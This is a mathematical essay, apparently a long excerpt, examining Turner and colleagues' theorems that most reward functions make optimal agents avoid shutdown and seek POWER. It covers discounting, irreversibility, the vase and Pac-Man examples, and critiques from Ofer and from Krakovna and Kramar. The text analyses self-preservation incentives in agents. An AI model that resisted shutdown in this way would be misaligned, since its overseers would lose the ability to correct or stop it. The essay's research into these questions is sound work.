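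In the orbit of the numbers 1 to 8, shutdown is best or ties for best in 9,828 cases, or 24.4%, just under the bound of a quarter. Ties can occur even though no two states have the same reward. For example, if shutdown has reward 5, lower left 4 and upper left 6, alternating between the two left states also averages 5. Shutdown and alternating then tie for best if lower right and upper right both have rewards below 5.

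Another way to count is to draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose shutdown's reward turns out to be x. Shutdown beats the right room if both lower right and upper right have rewards below x, which happens with probability x². To beat the left room, it needs lower left's reward to be below x, and the mean of the lower left and upper left rewards to be below x too. The probability of this is the area of the corresponding region of a unit square:

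- (3/2)x² if x is at most 1/2
- 2x − 1/2 − x²/2 if x is more than 1/2

Multiplying each expression by x² and integrating over its range of x gives 3/320 for the lower half and 217/960 for the upper half. The total is 226/960 = 113/480, so shutdown is average-optimal with probability of about 0.235. The same method gives the probabilities for the other non-dominated RSDs:

| Long-run pattern | Probability of being best | Approximate value |
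|---|---|---|
| Always in shutdown | 113/480 | 0.235 |
| Always in lower right | 113/480 | 0.235 |
| Always in upper right | 113/480 | 0.235 |
| Always in lower left | 96/480 | 0.200 |
| Half in lower left, half in upper left | 45/480 | 0.094 |

The probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal is 367/480, or about 0.765. The right room accounts for more of this (about 0.471) than the left room (about 0.294), as the theorem predicts for a distribution whose orbit has only one member.

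Shutdown is more likely to be best than staying in the lower left state, although both are 1-cycles. This is because the agent does better by alternating between lower left and upper left than by staying in lower left if upper left has a higher reward. Alternating is available only in the room that contains those two states.

The 113/480 figure is specific to uniform rewards, but other continuous distributions can't change it much. If the rewards are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, shutdown is certainly best when it has the highest reward of the five states that appear in the RSDs, which happens with probability 1/5. It can be best only when it has the highest reward of the four 1-cycles, which happens with probability 1/4. The probability that shutdown is best must therefore lie between 0.2 and 0.25.

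### Ties and the limits of "most"

With sparse rewards, where nearly every state has reward 0, ties can make up much of an orbit. In the orbit of reward functions with a single 1, avoiding shutdown is strictly better in four of the eight members, shutdown is strictly better in one, and the two tie in three. Shutdown is therefore average-optimal in four members, even though it is strictly better in only one, and avoiding shutdown is average-optimal in seven.

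Adding states that the agent can pass through only once makes this more pronounced. Suppose we lengthen the corridors into the rooms, bringing the total from 8 states to 100 without changing the long-run patterns. Of the 100 places where a single reward of 1 can go, four count against shutdown, one counts for it, and 95 are ties. The count among the untied members of the orbit is still four to one, even though long-run average reward gives the agent no reason to choose either way in 95% of the orbit.

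A majority of four to one means that, among reward functions that strictly distinguish between shutdown and the alternatives, four fifths favour avoiding shutdown. The share of all cases in which the agent avoids shutdown may differ, because the theorem does not specify what an agent does when it is indifferent between the two.

Even among these, "most" guarantees only half. In the comparison of the two rooms, for example, the orbit with a single reward of 1 has two members that favour the right room, two that favour the left, and four that favour neither. The right room has no advantage in this orbit, even though it contains a copy of the left and has an extra non-dominated RSD. It has a strict majority in other orbits, such as the one with two 1s.

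Turner and colleagues also prove that if most members favour D over D′, then at least half of the members of every orbit satisfy p(D) ≥ p(D′). This version counts ties in D's favour, so it can hold even when D never wins outright, as happens when every state has the same reward.

Most reward functions favour the right room over the left, and most favour the left room over shutdown, but the two majorities need not contain the same reward functions, so these comparisons don't combine into a ranking. Turner and colleagues make this point about POWER, their measure of how much an agent can achieve on average from a given state, and it also applies to average-optimality. To find how often an agent should avoid shutdown altogether, we have to compare shutdown with all the alternatives at once, as Corollary 6.14 does.

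## Average reward versus a discount factor close to one

Corollary 6.14 and the theorem behind it rank policies by long-run average reward. This is slightly different from ranking them for an agent whose discount factor is close to 1, though people often summarise the results that way. Average reward does not depend on anything that happens before the agent settles into its final pattern, while an agent with γ = 0.999 still gives those early steps a little weight.

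### Average-optimal, Blackwell-optimal and limit-optimal policies

An average-optimal policy achieves the best available RSD from every state. A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal for every discount factor γ above some threshold below 1. Turner and colleagues also define optimality at γ = 1 as a limit. For a given reward function, the set of optimal policies stops changing as γ approaches 1, and a policy is limit-optimal if it belongs to that final set.

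David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy. We can see why by comparing the values of two policies from the same state. Each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so their difference is too. Unless this difference is zero everywhere, it has finitely many zeros, so one policy has the higher value for all γ close enough to 1. Since there are finitely many policies and states, none of these comparisons changes once γ passes some threshold below 1. Any policy that is optimal just above that threshold stays optimal for every larger γ below 1.

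Turner and colleagues use a 1968 result by Lippman to bound how many different optimal sets can occur as γ varies. The bound is 2|S| + 1 times the number of pairs of visit distributions available from each state, summed over all states. In the eight-state world there are 84 pairs, which gives a bound of 17 × 84 = 1,428. The true number is probably far smaller, but any finite bound means the set eventually stops changing as γ approaches 1. In a finite MDP, "limit-optimal" and "Blackwell-optimal" therefore describe the same policies.

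Every Blackwell-optimal policy is also average-optimal. For all γ close enough to 1, its value is at least as high as every other policy's. Multiplying these values by 1 − γ and letting γ approach 1 gives the average rewards, so its average reward is also at least as high. The converse is false, because a policy can take a detour that loses reward for a finite number of steps without lowering its average reward.

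### When rewards on the way decide

If one recurrent state distribution (RSD) is strictly better than the others reachable from the start state, average-optimal and Blackwell-optimal policies both end up in it, though they may take different routes. If several RSDs tie for best, the two kinds of policy can end up in different ones.

For γ near 1, a policy's value is approximately g/(1 − γ) + h, where g is its average reward and h is a constant that depends on the rewards along the way. Average-optimality requires only the highest g, while Blackwell-optimality also requires the highest h among policies with that g.

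Suppose that in the eight-state world shutdown and the lower right state both have reward 1, and every other state has 0. Both have an average reward of 1, so an average-optimal policy can go to either. But going to shutdown has a discounted value of γ/(1 − γ), and going to the lower right state has γ²/(1 − γ). The difference is γ, so shutdown is better for every discount factor between 0 and 1. If we raise the right entry's reward to 3, going right becomes better.

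Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, including at γ = 1. So if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also does for discount factors close enough to 1. They conjecture but do not prove that optimal policies at γ near 1 tend to seek power by accumulating resources. They leave it to future work to connect the probability of being average-optimal with the probability of being optimal at γ near 1.

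Part of the missing connection follows from the paper's lemmas. If the rewards come from a continuous distribution, two different RSDs tie with probability zero. The probability that an optimal policy ends up in a given set of RSDs then approaches that set's average optimality probability as γ approaches 1. In the eight-state world with independent uniform rewards, the probability that shutdown is optimal therefore approaches the earlier figure of 113/480. As γ approaches 0, it approaches 1/3, because the optimal choice then depends only on which of the three next states has the highest reward.

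A similar result holds for orbits. Suppose each reward function in an orbit has one strictly best RSD. Each function then has a threshold for γ above which its optimal policies lead to that RSD. Because the orbit is finite, there is a largest threshold, and the theorem's majority holds for every γ above it. Other orbits may need a higher threshold.

With ties, the majority can reverse. Consider a world with four states, in which the agent can go from the start either to shutdown or through a corridor state to another terminal state. Suppose three states have reward 1 and one has reward 0. The orbit has four members:

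| State with reward 0 | Better by average reward | Better for every γ between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Tie | Tie |
| Shutdown | Other terminal state | Other terminal state |
| Corridor | Tie | Shutdown |
| Other terminal state | Shutdown | Shutdown |

Under average reward, the count is one to one, as Corollary 6.14 allows. With discounting, it is two to one in favour of shutdown, however close γ is to 1. Adding more terminal states at the end of the corridor doesn't always fix this. If the corridor has two states, putting the 0 in either of them makes shutdown strictly better, while survival is strictly better only if the 0 is at shutdown.

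So it matters whether we state the theorem for average-optimal or Blackwell-optimal policies. Earlier accounts used the term "farsighted", and *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a blog post about the same line of work, explains that infinitely farsighted agents care about average reward over time. The post also lists the early theorems' assumptions, including that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Under that assumption, replacing "average-optimal" with "Blackwell-optimal" would not change the probabilities of where the agent ends up. The final theorem covers every reward function, including those with ties, and the same replacement would make it false, as the four-state world shows.

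### More POWER but less often optimal

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action that leads to more POWER is less likely to be optimal. The agent chooses between two actions, N and NE, and the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, the state after N has POWER 3/4 and the state after NE has POWER 2/3. But N is optimal with probability 1/3, and NE with probability 2/3.

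Every non-dominated RSD the agent can reach after NE is also available after N, so choosing N never lowers the best average reward the agent can get. NE can be better than N only because Turner and colleagues define optimality at γ = 1 as a limit, so early rewards break ties in average reward.

We can reproduce these numbers in a world with a start state and three others, A, B and C. From the start, the agent can go to A or B. From A it can stay or move to B, from B it can stay or move to C, and C is terminal. Going to A first leaves all three states available, while going to B first leaves only B and C.

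| Measure | Go to A first | Go to B first |
|---|---|---|
| POWER of the next state at γ = 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Probability of being average-optimal | 1 | 2/3 |
| Probability of being optimal in the limit | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The first row gives the expected highest reward among three states and among two. Going to A first is always average-optimal, because the agent can still move on to B or C. But in the limit as the discount factor approaches one, going to A first is optimal only if A has the highest reward of the three, since otherwise it delays the agent by a step.

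In this world, the gap between 1/3 and 2/3 comes from a preference for the shorter route. The extra step through A loses reward because the agent receives A's reward instead of the higher reward of its destination. If A had a very high reward but the agent couldn't stay there, the detour could be worthwhile.

POWER ranks the actions in the opposite order because of the sizes of the gains and losses. If A has the highest reward, an agent that goes to B first loses some reward at every step forever. If B or C has the highest reward, an agent that goes to A first loses less than 1 in total as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues describe this as a difference between a mean and a median, since POWER averages how much reward the agent can get, while optimality probability measures how often an action is optimal.

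This kind of tie doesn't arise in a choice between shutdown and survival, because no other RSD is available after shutdown. But early rewards still matter at any fixed γ below 1.

### How delay changes the count

Suppose the agent can enter shutdown immediately and receive a reward of x at every step from then on. Alternatively, it can go down a corridor and choose among n other terminal states, each k steps further away than shutdown. The corridor states have reward 0, and the rewards of shutdown and the other terminal states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

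Let M be the highest reward among the n other terminal states. From the next step onwards, shutdown is worth x/(1 − γ) and the best alternative is worth γᵏM/(1 − γ). Survival is therefore optimal if x is less than γᵏM. Since x is uniform, the probability of this is the expected value of γᵏM, and the expected value of M is n/(n + 1). So

P(survival is optimal) = γᵏ · n/(n + 1)

With three other terminal states, this gives:

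| Extra steps | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.00002 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

With ten extra steps, the probability that survival is optimal exceeds one half only if γ is above about 0.96. At lower discount factors, adding more terminal states raises this probability very little. Even with a million of them, it can't exceed γᵏ, where k is the number of extra steps. For ten extra steps at γ = 0.9, that limit is about 0.35.

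According to an early version of the theory, quoted in *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, most farsighted agents would act to prevent shutdown "no matter how complex the preventative action". This makes sense for average reward, but at any fixed γ below 1, a long enough corridor with no rewards makes shutdown optimal for most of these reward functions.

The threshold also depends on the particular rewards. If M is greater than x, survival is optimal when γ is above (x/M)^(1/k). With ten extra steps and M = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.988 when x = 0.8 and about 0.9999 when x = 0.899. As x approaches M, the threshold approaches 1, so no single discount factor below 1 makes survival optimal for every reward function with M greater than x. At γ = 0.99, survival is optimal under average reward but shutdown is optimal under discounting for about 7% of reward functions.

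The empty corridor is a harsh assumption, though. Suppose the corridor states' rewards are also independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The probability that survival is optimal is then

(1 − γᵏ)/2 + γᵏ · n/(n + 1)

With three terminal states and ten extra steps, the probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9 and 0.73 at γ = 0.99. Delay still weakens the tendency to avoid shutdown in this version, but doesn't reverse it, because the probability never falls below one half.

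### Matching routes as well as destinations

Another result from Turner and colleagues, Proposition 6.9, holds for every discount factor. It compares two actions by matching the complete visit distributions they make available, so both the routes and the long-run patterns have to match. If the agent has no other way to reach the states that follow these actions, and the options after one action contain a copy of those after the other, then most reward functions favour the first action.

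Proposition 6.9 applies to the two rooms of the eight-state world because the agent reaches matching states after the same number of steps. Going right is therefore favoured over going left at every γ, not just in the long run. The proposition doesn't apply to shutdown and the left room, because the agent can settle in shutdown after one step but must pass through the left entry before settling in that room. Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries that Proposition 6.9 requires as hard to satisfy. Considering only average reward removes the need to match the routes.

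They also show how to change the rewards so that an agent behaves the same way under a different discount factor. In the earlier example, shutdown has reward 0.6, the lower right state has 1 and the others have 0, so shutdown is optimal at γ = 0.5. Their construction produces a new reward function that has the same optimal policies and optimal values at γ = 0.9 as the original has at γ = 0.5. The new rewards are 0.12 for shutdown, 0.2 for the lower right state, −0.8 for the right entry and the upper right state, −0.48 for the start, and 0 for the left room. Going to shutdown is still worth 1.2 from the next step, compared with 1 for going right.

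Shutdown can therefore be optimal even when the discount factor is high. But the new rewards are not a permutation of the old ones, so we can't use this construction to determine how the count within an orbit changes with γ.

### A threshold that does not depend on the rewards

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) proves a majority result for discount factors below 1. This is possible partly because the agent in its model receives the shutdown state's reward only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model the agent receives that reward forever.

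The agent faces a choice in a state that it never visited during training. One action always leads to shutdown, and the others lead elsewhere. All rewards are non-negative. The argument uses states that the agent can be certain of reaching and then revisiting forever. For such a state c, let V be the expected discounted number of visits to c, counted from the step after the choice. V grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so it is greater than 1 for every γ above some threshold.

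Suppose γ is above this threshold and shutdown is optimal. Let the reward of shutdown be r and the reward of c be q. Shutdown is worth γr, while repeatedly visiting c is worth at least γVq. Since shutdown is optimal, r is at least Vq, so r is greater than q. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown is worth only γq, while repeatedly visiting c is worth at least γVr, which is more. So the optimal policy no longer chooses shutdown.

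There is one exception. If shutdown and every state within reach have reward 0, the swap changes nothing and all the choices remain tied.

If n revisitable states meet the threshold, each provides a different swap. Every reward function that leads to shutdown then has n partners that lead the agent to avoid it, so the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions in which the two sides don't tie. As γ increases, more states may meet the threshold, which would raise this lower bound.

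The threshold depends on how quickly and how often the agent can visit a state, but not on the rewards. If the agent reaches a state ten steps later than it could have reached shutdown, and then stays there, V is γ¹⁰/(1 − γ), which is greater than 1 when γ is above about 0.835. In the delay example with an empty corridor, three alternatives and γ = 0.9, giving the shutdown reward only once raises the probability that survival is optimal from 0.26 to about 0.99.

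The proof doesn't apply to a shutdown state that gives reward forever. Its discounted visit count is then 1/(1 − γ), the highest that any state can have, and a state that takes longer to reach always has a lower count. Suppose shutdown has reward 0.8 and an alternative ten steps further away has 0.79. If the two rewards are swapped at γ = 0.99, shutdown is still better, because the alternative's 0.8 is discounted to about 0.72, which is less than shutdown's 0.79.

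Krakovna and Kramar also change which reward functions they consider. They assume that the agent learns a goal that works like a reward function, and that training selects this goal at random from the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour on the training data is optimal. They call these reward functions the training-compatible goal set. For example, in the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level are both compatible with the agent's training behaviour.

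They further assume that the agent can't return to any training state from the new state. Shutdown and the states the agent can revisit are then all outside the training data, so swapping their rewards doesn't change any reward the agent received in training. They conclude that the new reward function is still training-compatible.

That last step depends on judging optimality only by the training data. If the agent could have reached the new state during training but never took the action that leads there, the swap might make that state valuable enough that the agent should have taken the action. Its training behaviour would then be suboptimal in the full MDP. The swap is safe if no action in the training states leads to the new part of the world.

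## Irreversible choices as a precondition

A finite delay does not affect long-run average reward, so an agent that maximizes this average has no reason to avoid any particular move if it can always return to where it was. We can therefore use the theorem about larger sets of cycles to predict which move an agent will make only if the move makes some cycles permanently unreachable.

### Worlds where the agent can always get back

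MDP theory classifies worlds by how freely an agent can move between states. A world is communicating if, for any two states, some policy gives the agent a chance of getting from the first to the second. It is weakly communicating if it has one set of states that the agent can't leave but in which it can get from any state to any other, and all other states are transient under every policy. It is multichain if some policy produces two or more recurrent classes, and unichain otherwise.

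| World | Communicating | Weakly communicating | Multichain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way ring of ten states | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ten states, each with an arrow to every state including itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right room with its entry | No | Yes | Yes |
| The whole eight-state world | No | No | Yes |

The second row shows that a multichain world need not contain irreversible choices. If the agent stays put in every state, that world has ten recurrent classes, but under a different policy the agent could leave any of them at the next step. The theorem depends on whether the world is weakly communicating. If it is, the best average reward is the same from every state.

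To see this for a communicating world, let C be the recurrent class with the highest average reward that any policy can produce. Inside C, the agent follows the policy that produces it. Everywhere else, it takes the first step of a shortest route to C. If moves are random, the agent may stray from the route, but it always has some chance of reaching C within a fixed number of steps, so it eventually gets there with probability 1. The steps before that don't affect the long-run average, so the agent gets C's average reward wherever it starts. The same holds in a weakly communicating world, because the agent eventually leaves the transient states under every policy.

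Whatever the agent does first, it therefore lands in a state from which it can still achieve the same best average. This holds only for an action taken once. A stationary policy makes the same choice every time it returns to a state, so even in a communicating world it can do badly by repeating a bad choice forever. The theorem still applies to what the agent does repeatedly. In the ten-state world of the table, staying in any given state is best for a tenth of the permutations when all the rewards differ, but that gives the agent no reason to avoid visiting the state.

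A world with a terminal shutdown state is weakly communicating only if the agent is certain to be shut down eventually, whatever it does. Such a world can be unichain only under the same condition.

### How reversibility limits differences in POWER

POWER, the measure of how much an agent can achieve on average from a state, behaves in a similar way. Turner and colleagues define it as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

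where V* is the value of an optimal policy and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s now, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front rescales the result so that it lies between the lowest and highest possible rewards.

Proposition 5.5 concerns two states, s and s′, that can each reach the other in one step with certainty. If all rewards lie between b and c, then

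|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ)

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the two states differ in POWER by at most 0.01.

The bound follows from what an agent in s can do. It can spend one step moving to s′ and then behave as it would have done from there. That step has a weight of 1 − γ and brings a reward of at least b, so

POWER(s, γ) ≥ (1 − γ)b + γ · POWER(s′, γ)

Rearranging this gives POWER(s′, γ) − POWER(s, γ) ≤ (1 − γ)(POWER(s′, γ) − b). Since POWER is at most c, the right-hand side is at most (1 − γ)(c − b). The same argument with s and s′ exchanged gives the bound in the other direction.

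In the left room of the eight-state world, the upper and lower states can reach each other in one step. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.99, the lower state has POWER 0.5838 and the upper state 0.5829, a difference of less than 0.001. Shutdown has POWER 0.5. As γ approaches 1, the gap between shutdown and the lower left state approaches 1/12 rather than 0, because an agent can't leave shutdown.

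If a return trip takes k steps each way, the same argument gives a bound of (c − b)(1 − γᵏ). At γ = 0.99 and a reward range of 1, the bound is about 0.096 for ten steps and 0.63 for a hundred. For any fixed k, the bound goes to zero as γ approaches 1, but at a fixed discount factor, a choice that takes a hundred steps to undo can still matter a lot.

### When a fork in the road is enough

Turner and colleagues give a condition that can be checked without the full theorem. Suppose that at a fork, two actions, *a* and *a′*, lead to disjoint sets of RSDs, and the set after *a* contains a copy of the set after *a′*. Then *a* is average-optimal over *a′* for most reward functions, and *a* tends to lead to more POWER when γ = 1. They think such forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

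Each set must include every RSD the agent can still reach from the state the action leads to. The sets are disjoint if no RSD belongs to both. In a deterministic world, this implies that neither action can be undone. If the agent could return to the fork after taking a, it could then take a′, so the RSDs available after a′ would belong to both sets.

If a and a′ are the only actions at the fork, no RSDs lie outside the two sets, so the theorem's disjointness condition holds automatically. If there is a third action, we still have to check that its non-dominated RSDs share no states with the RSDs in those sets.

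The choice between the two rooms of the eight-state world is of this kind. Three other cases show what happens when the sets overlap.

### Entering a spot and staying there

Suppose a robot starts at the left end of a corridor with three spots: left, middle and right. It can stand still on any spot or move to the next one, and each spot has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The robot should settle in the middle for one third of reward functions, in line with Corollary 6.14.

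The robot should move from the left end to the middle spot for two thirds of reward functions, either to stay there or to reach the right end. The fork criterion doesn't apply, since all three spots remain available whether the robot moves or waits. If the middle spot were a pit with no way out, the robot should enter it only if the middle has a higher reward than the left end, which is true for half of reward functions.

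### Breaking a vase now or later

Turner and colleagues also consider a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. They suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately, because breaking it strictly reduces the robot's options. The word "immediately" is essential, as a small model shows.

The robot steps from a doorway onto the first of two spots, either breaking the vase or leaving it intact. After that it can move between the two spots or stand still, and it can break an intact vase at any step. It can't mend the vase or go back to the doorway. Apart from the doorway, there are four states: first or second spot, with the vase intact or broken. Their rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution.

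The highest reward is equally likely to be in any of the four states, so the vase ends up broken for half of reward functions. The probability that the robot should break it on the first move is lower. In the limit as γ approaches 1, there are three possibilities:

- If the best state has an intact vase (probability 1/2), the robot should not break it.
- If the best state is the first spot with a broken vase (1/4), the robot should break it at once.
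- If the best state is the second spot with a broken vase (1/4), the robot reaches it in two steps either way. It should break the vase on the first step only if the first spot has a higher reward with the vase broken than intact, which happens half the time.

The total probability of breaking the vase on the first move is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. So leaving the vase alone for now is optimal for most reward functions, although leaving it alone forever is optimal for only half. Proposition 6.9, which matches whole routes, guarantees that breaking the vase at once isn't optimal for a majority of reward functions at any discount factor in this model.

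Average reward alone gives a weaker result. Leaving the vase intact on the first move is always average-optimal, since the robot can break it later. Breaking it at once is also average-optimal for half of reward functions, so the two moves tie for those functions. The fork criterion doesn't apply, because the robot can reach the broken-vase states after either move.

### Moving on along a one-way street

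A chain of five states shows most clearly that having more options in a state doesn't make staying there more likely to be optimal. The agent can stay in its current state or move to the next, but it can never go back. The last state has no exit, so we can think of it as shutdown. When rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, staying in a state is average-optimal only if its reward is the highest among the states the agent can still reach. The POWER column assumes a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

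| State | Cycles still reachable | POWER at γ = 1 | Probability that moving on is average-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| Second | 4 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| Third | 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Fourth | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Fifth (shutdown) | 1 | 1/2 | No choice |

Moving on from the first state is average-optimal for four fifths of reward functions, although it makes one of the five cycles permanently unreachable. An agent that always chose the action leading to the most POWER would never leave the first state.

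This is because waiting keeps all five cycles available only if the agent later leaves the first state. A stationary policy that stays there once will stay there forever, so it achieves just one of the five. If the agent could wait for a step and then move on, its average reward would be the same as if it had moved on immediately. But for discount factors close enough to 1, waiting in a state that isn't the best one loses a little reward, so moving on immediately is optimal for the same four fifths of reward functions.

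This is consistent with the claim about shutdown, because an agent may move towards shutdown in most steps and still usually avoid it. It reaches the last state only if it moves on four times, which has probability 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/5. For the other four fifths of reward functions it stops earlier, as we would expect from Corollary 6.14.

In the chain, staying leaves five options and moving leaves four, but most reward functions favour moving, even under average reward. This contradicts a common summary of the theorem. *From single choice to successive choices* describes Turner's result as showing that if one action leaves more "options" than another, most of each orbit has optimal policies that take it. The post adds that the result holds for all distributions only under average reward.

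Turner gave an everyday example in an earlier post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, with the same structure as the three-state world in which going to A first leads to more POWER but is usually a detour. Trade school leads to one career and leaves college, with its two careers, open for later, but going straight to college is better for most goals. Turner wrote that the example ruled out any theorem saying that agents simply seek the future states with the most power.

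### Turner's exchange with Ofer

The one-way street comes from a long argument in the comments under one of Turner's blog posts about the paper. A critic posting as Ofer compared the chain to a car that can't turn round. He accepted that no theorem of this kind could cover every MDP, but he objected that the paper didn't give a reasonably simple description of the MDPs its main claim covered, or explain why results about them were useful. He counted about 19 non-trivial definitions that a reader would need to work out which MDPs those were.

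Turner answered that the chain supported his theory, since average-optimal policies tend to end up in a state other than the last. Ofer replied that he was asking about the abstract's claim that one should expect optimal policies to seek power in the environments covered. He said this was false of the chain and asked which condition the chain violated. Turner stated the fork criterion and explained that the chain fails it because the sets of cycles overlap. He agreed that the paper needed to state this principle and did not. The current text includes the fork criterion in a short section on reasoning about other environments.

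Turner still maintained that the theorems cover an interesting set of environments, because he could almost always use them to reason about a new one he imagined. He also thought the paper was already cautious enough about its limits. He said he had concentrated on survival because a dead agent can't do other things, so death automatically satisfies the criterion.

If an agent that survives now can still be shut down later, "always in shutdown" is available after both actions, so the two sets overlap. The conclusion still holds because Corollary 6.14 compares shutdown with every other RSD. If one of those others is strictly best, the agent must survive now to reach it.

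They also disagreed about the vase. Ofer pointed out that swapping "intact" and "broken" in every state turns each reward function that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken one. Reward functions that ignore the vase are unaffected. By this count, the reward functions that favour preserving it are not a majority. Turner replied that they were both right, and that he had meant only that most agents would not break the vase immediately. Ofer thought the swap refuted that claim too.

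In the small model above, Ofer is right about where the vase ends up, but Turner is right about the first move. The swap doesn't settle the first move because the robot can break an intact vase but can't mend a broken one, so its options aren't symmetric under the swap. Ofer is also right about indifference. If rewards depend only on where the robot is, whether or when it breaks the vase doesn't affect its reward, so it has no tendency to protect the vase.

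Ofer later summarised his objections in another discussion, saying that the theorems don't apply in states from which the agent can take a reversible action, and generally don't apply where moves are random. The first objection is too broad. Corollary 6.14 applies at the first state of the chain, where staying put is a reversible action, and it correctly predicts that the agent will usually not end up in shutdown. But at that state, we can't infer that an action is more often optimal because it keeps more options open. The informal accounts of the theorem relied on that inference, so Ofer's complaint about how they presented the result was fair.

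### Choices that are almost irreversible

Most real choices are neither perfectly reversible nor completely final. Suppose an agent can move freely between three ordinary states and can also enter a fourth, X, which is hard to leave. It can stay in any state as long as it likes. At each step in X, it can try to move to an ordinary state of its choice, and it succeeds with probability ε.

If ε is 0, X is a terminal state. If all four rewards are also drawn independently from one continuous distribution, entering X is average-optimal only when X has the highest reward, which is true for a quarter of reward functions. If ε is above 0, however small, the world is communicating and entering X doesn't reduce the long-run average reward the agent can achieve, so the result at γ = 1 no longer holds. If ε is one in a million, the agent waits a million steps on average to leave X, but those steps don't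 affect the long-run average.

With a discount factor below 1, the wait does have a cost. Let M be the highest reward among the ordinary states and x the reward of X, with x less than M. An agent that enters X and then keeps trying to leave has a rescaled value lower than M by

(M − x) · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γε)

The fraction on the right is the share of discounted time that the agent expects to spend stuck in X:

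| Chance of leaving per step | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 91% | 50% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 91% | 50% | 0 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The share is about one half when ε equals 1 − γ, that is, when the expected wait of 1/ε steps equals the agent's effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. X is practically terminal for this agent if the wait is much longer than the horizon, and a brief interruption if it is much shorter.

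The share of reward functions for which the agent should avoid X doesn't depend on ε. For every γ between 0 and 1, going to X first is optimal only if X has the highest reward, so going elsewhere is optimal for three quarters of reward functions, even if ε is 1 and the agent can always leave X. But ε does affect how much the agent loses by going to X. Suppose M is 0.9, x is 0.4 and γ is 0.99. If ε is 1, entering X lowers the rescaled value by 0.005, so the agent would give up almost nothing to avoid it. If ε is 0.001, entering X lowers it by about 0.455, and a long detour around X would be worth taking.

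## Modelling shutdown as one absorbing state or as something richer

Turner and colleagues model shutdown as one state with no exit, whose reward varies like that of any other state. Their conclusion about shutdown depends on both features. Other models of a switched-off agent are just as reasonable, and some weaken or reverse the conclusion.

### From ending elsewhere to avoiding shutdown

The argument has four premises:

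1. Shutdown is a terminal state.
2. The agent can be certain of reaching at least one other 1-cycle and staying there.
3. When another 1-cycle is available, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere other than shutdown (Corollary 6.14).
4. An agent can't pass through a terminal state on its way to somewhere else.

So for most reward functions, an agent that maximises long-run average reward should avoid shutdown. The fourth premise turns a claim about where the agent ends up into a claim about what it does on the way.

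The second premise requires the agent to be able to stay on. Turner and colleagues write that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". If an operator can cut the power whatever the agent does, every policy ends in shutdown and there are no alternatives to count.

The last step is valid only in a deterministic environment, where a policy that enters shutdown is certain to end there. If transitions are random, a policy that leads to shutdown 99% of the time still has an RSD other than "always in shutdown", so the corollary counts it as ending elsewhere.

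### Dying now and dying later in Pac-Man

Turner and colleagues apply the argument to Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze and dies on meeting a ghost. They keep the rules of movement, drop the score, and let the reward function vary. Suppose the ghosts follow fixed rules, so that the same moves always produce the same game. In the position they consider, going left kills the player, and the game enters a terminal "game over" state that shows the final configuration. The player can reach thousands of RSDs by going in other directions, including many 1-cycles, so most reward functions favour not going left.

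Each game-over state shows how the game ended, so dying here and dying two corridors away lead to different terminal states. The alternatives to dying here therefore include 1-cycles that are other deaths. If the ghosts never stand still, no state with a live player can repeat at the next step, so every 1-cycle is a state in which the game has ended.

A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose there are ten game-over states. The player enters one of them by going left now, and can reach the other nine later. The player can also stay alive forever by following a loop in which the game alternates between two configurations. If we draw all the rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the loop is best when the mean of two rewards is higher than the largest of ten others. With N game-over states, the probability of this is

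(4 − 2^(1−N)) / ((N + 1)(N + 2))

For N = 10, this gives:

| Long-run outcome | Probability of being best |
|---|---|
| Die now by going left | 9.7% |
| Die later in one of the nine other configurations | 87.3% |
| Stay alive forever | 3.0% |

Avoiding the nearby ghost is optimal for about 90% of reward functions, but dying eventually is still optimal for 97%. Survival would be optimal for more reward functions in a maze with many loops, so these figures don't describe the real game. They do show that avoiding this death is different from never dying, and Corollary 6.14 supports only the claim about avoiding this death. In his dissertation, Turner describes the result as showing that most reward functions give optimal Pac-Man agents an incentive to stay alive. That is right about the next move but too strong for the whole game.

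The stronger claim still fails if all the game-over states are merged into one. Suppose a world has two live states that the player can alternate between and one game-over state. The game-over state is the only 1-cycle, so the corollary doesn't apply. If one state has reward 1 and the other two have 0, staying alive is better in two of the three permutations, but if two states have reward 1 and one has 0, dying is better in two of the three. Whether staying alive is better in most permutations therefore depends on the orbit.

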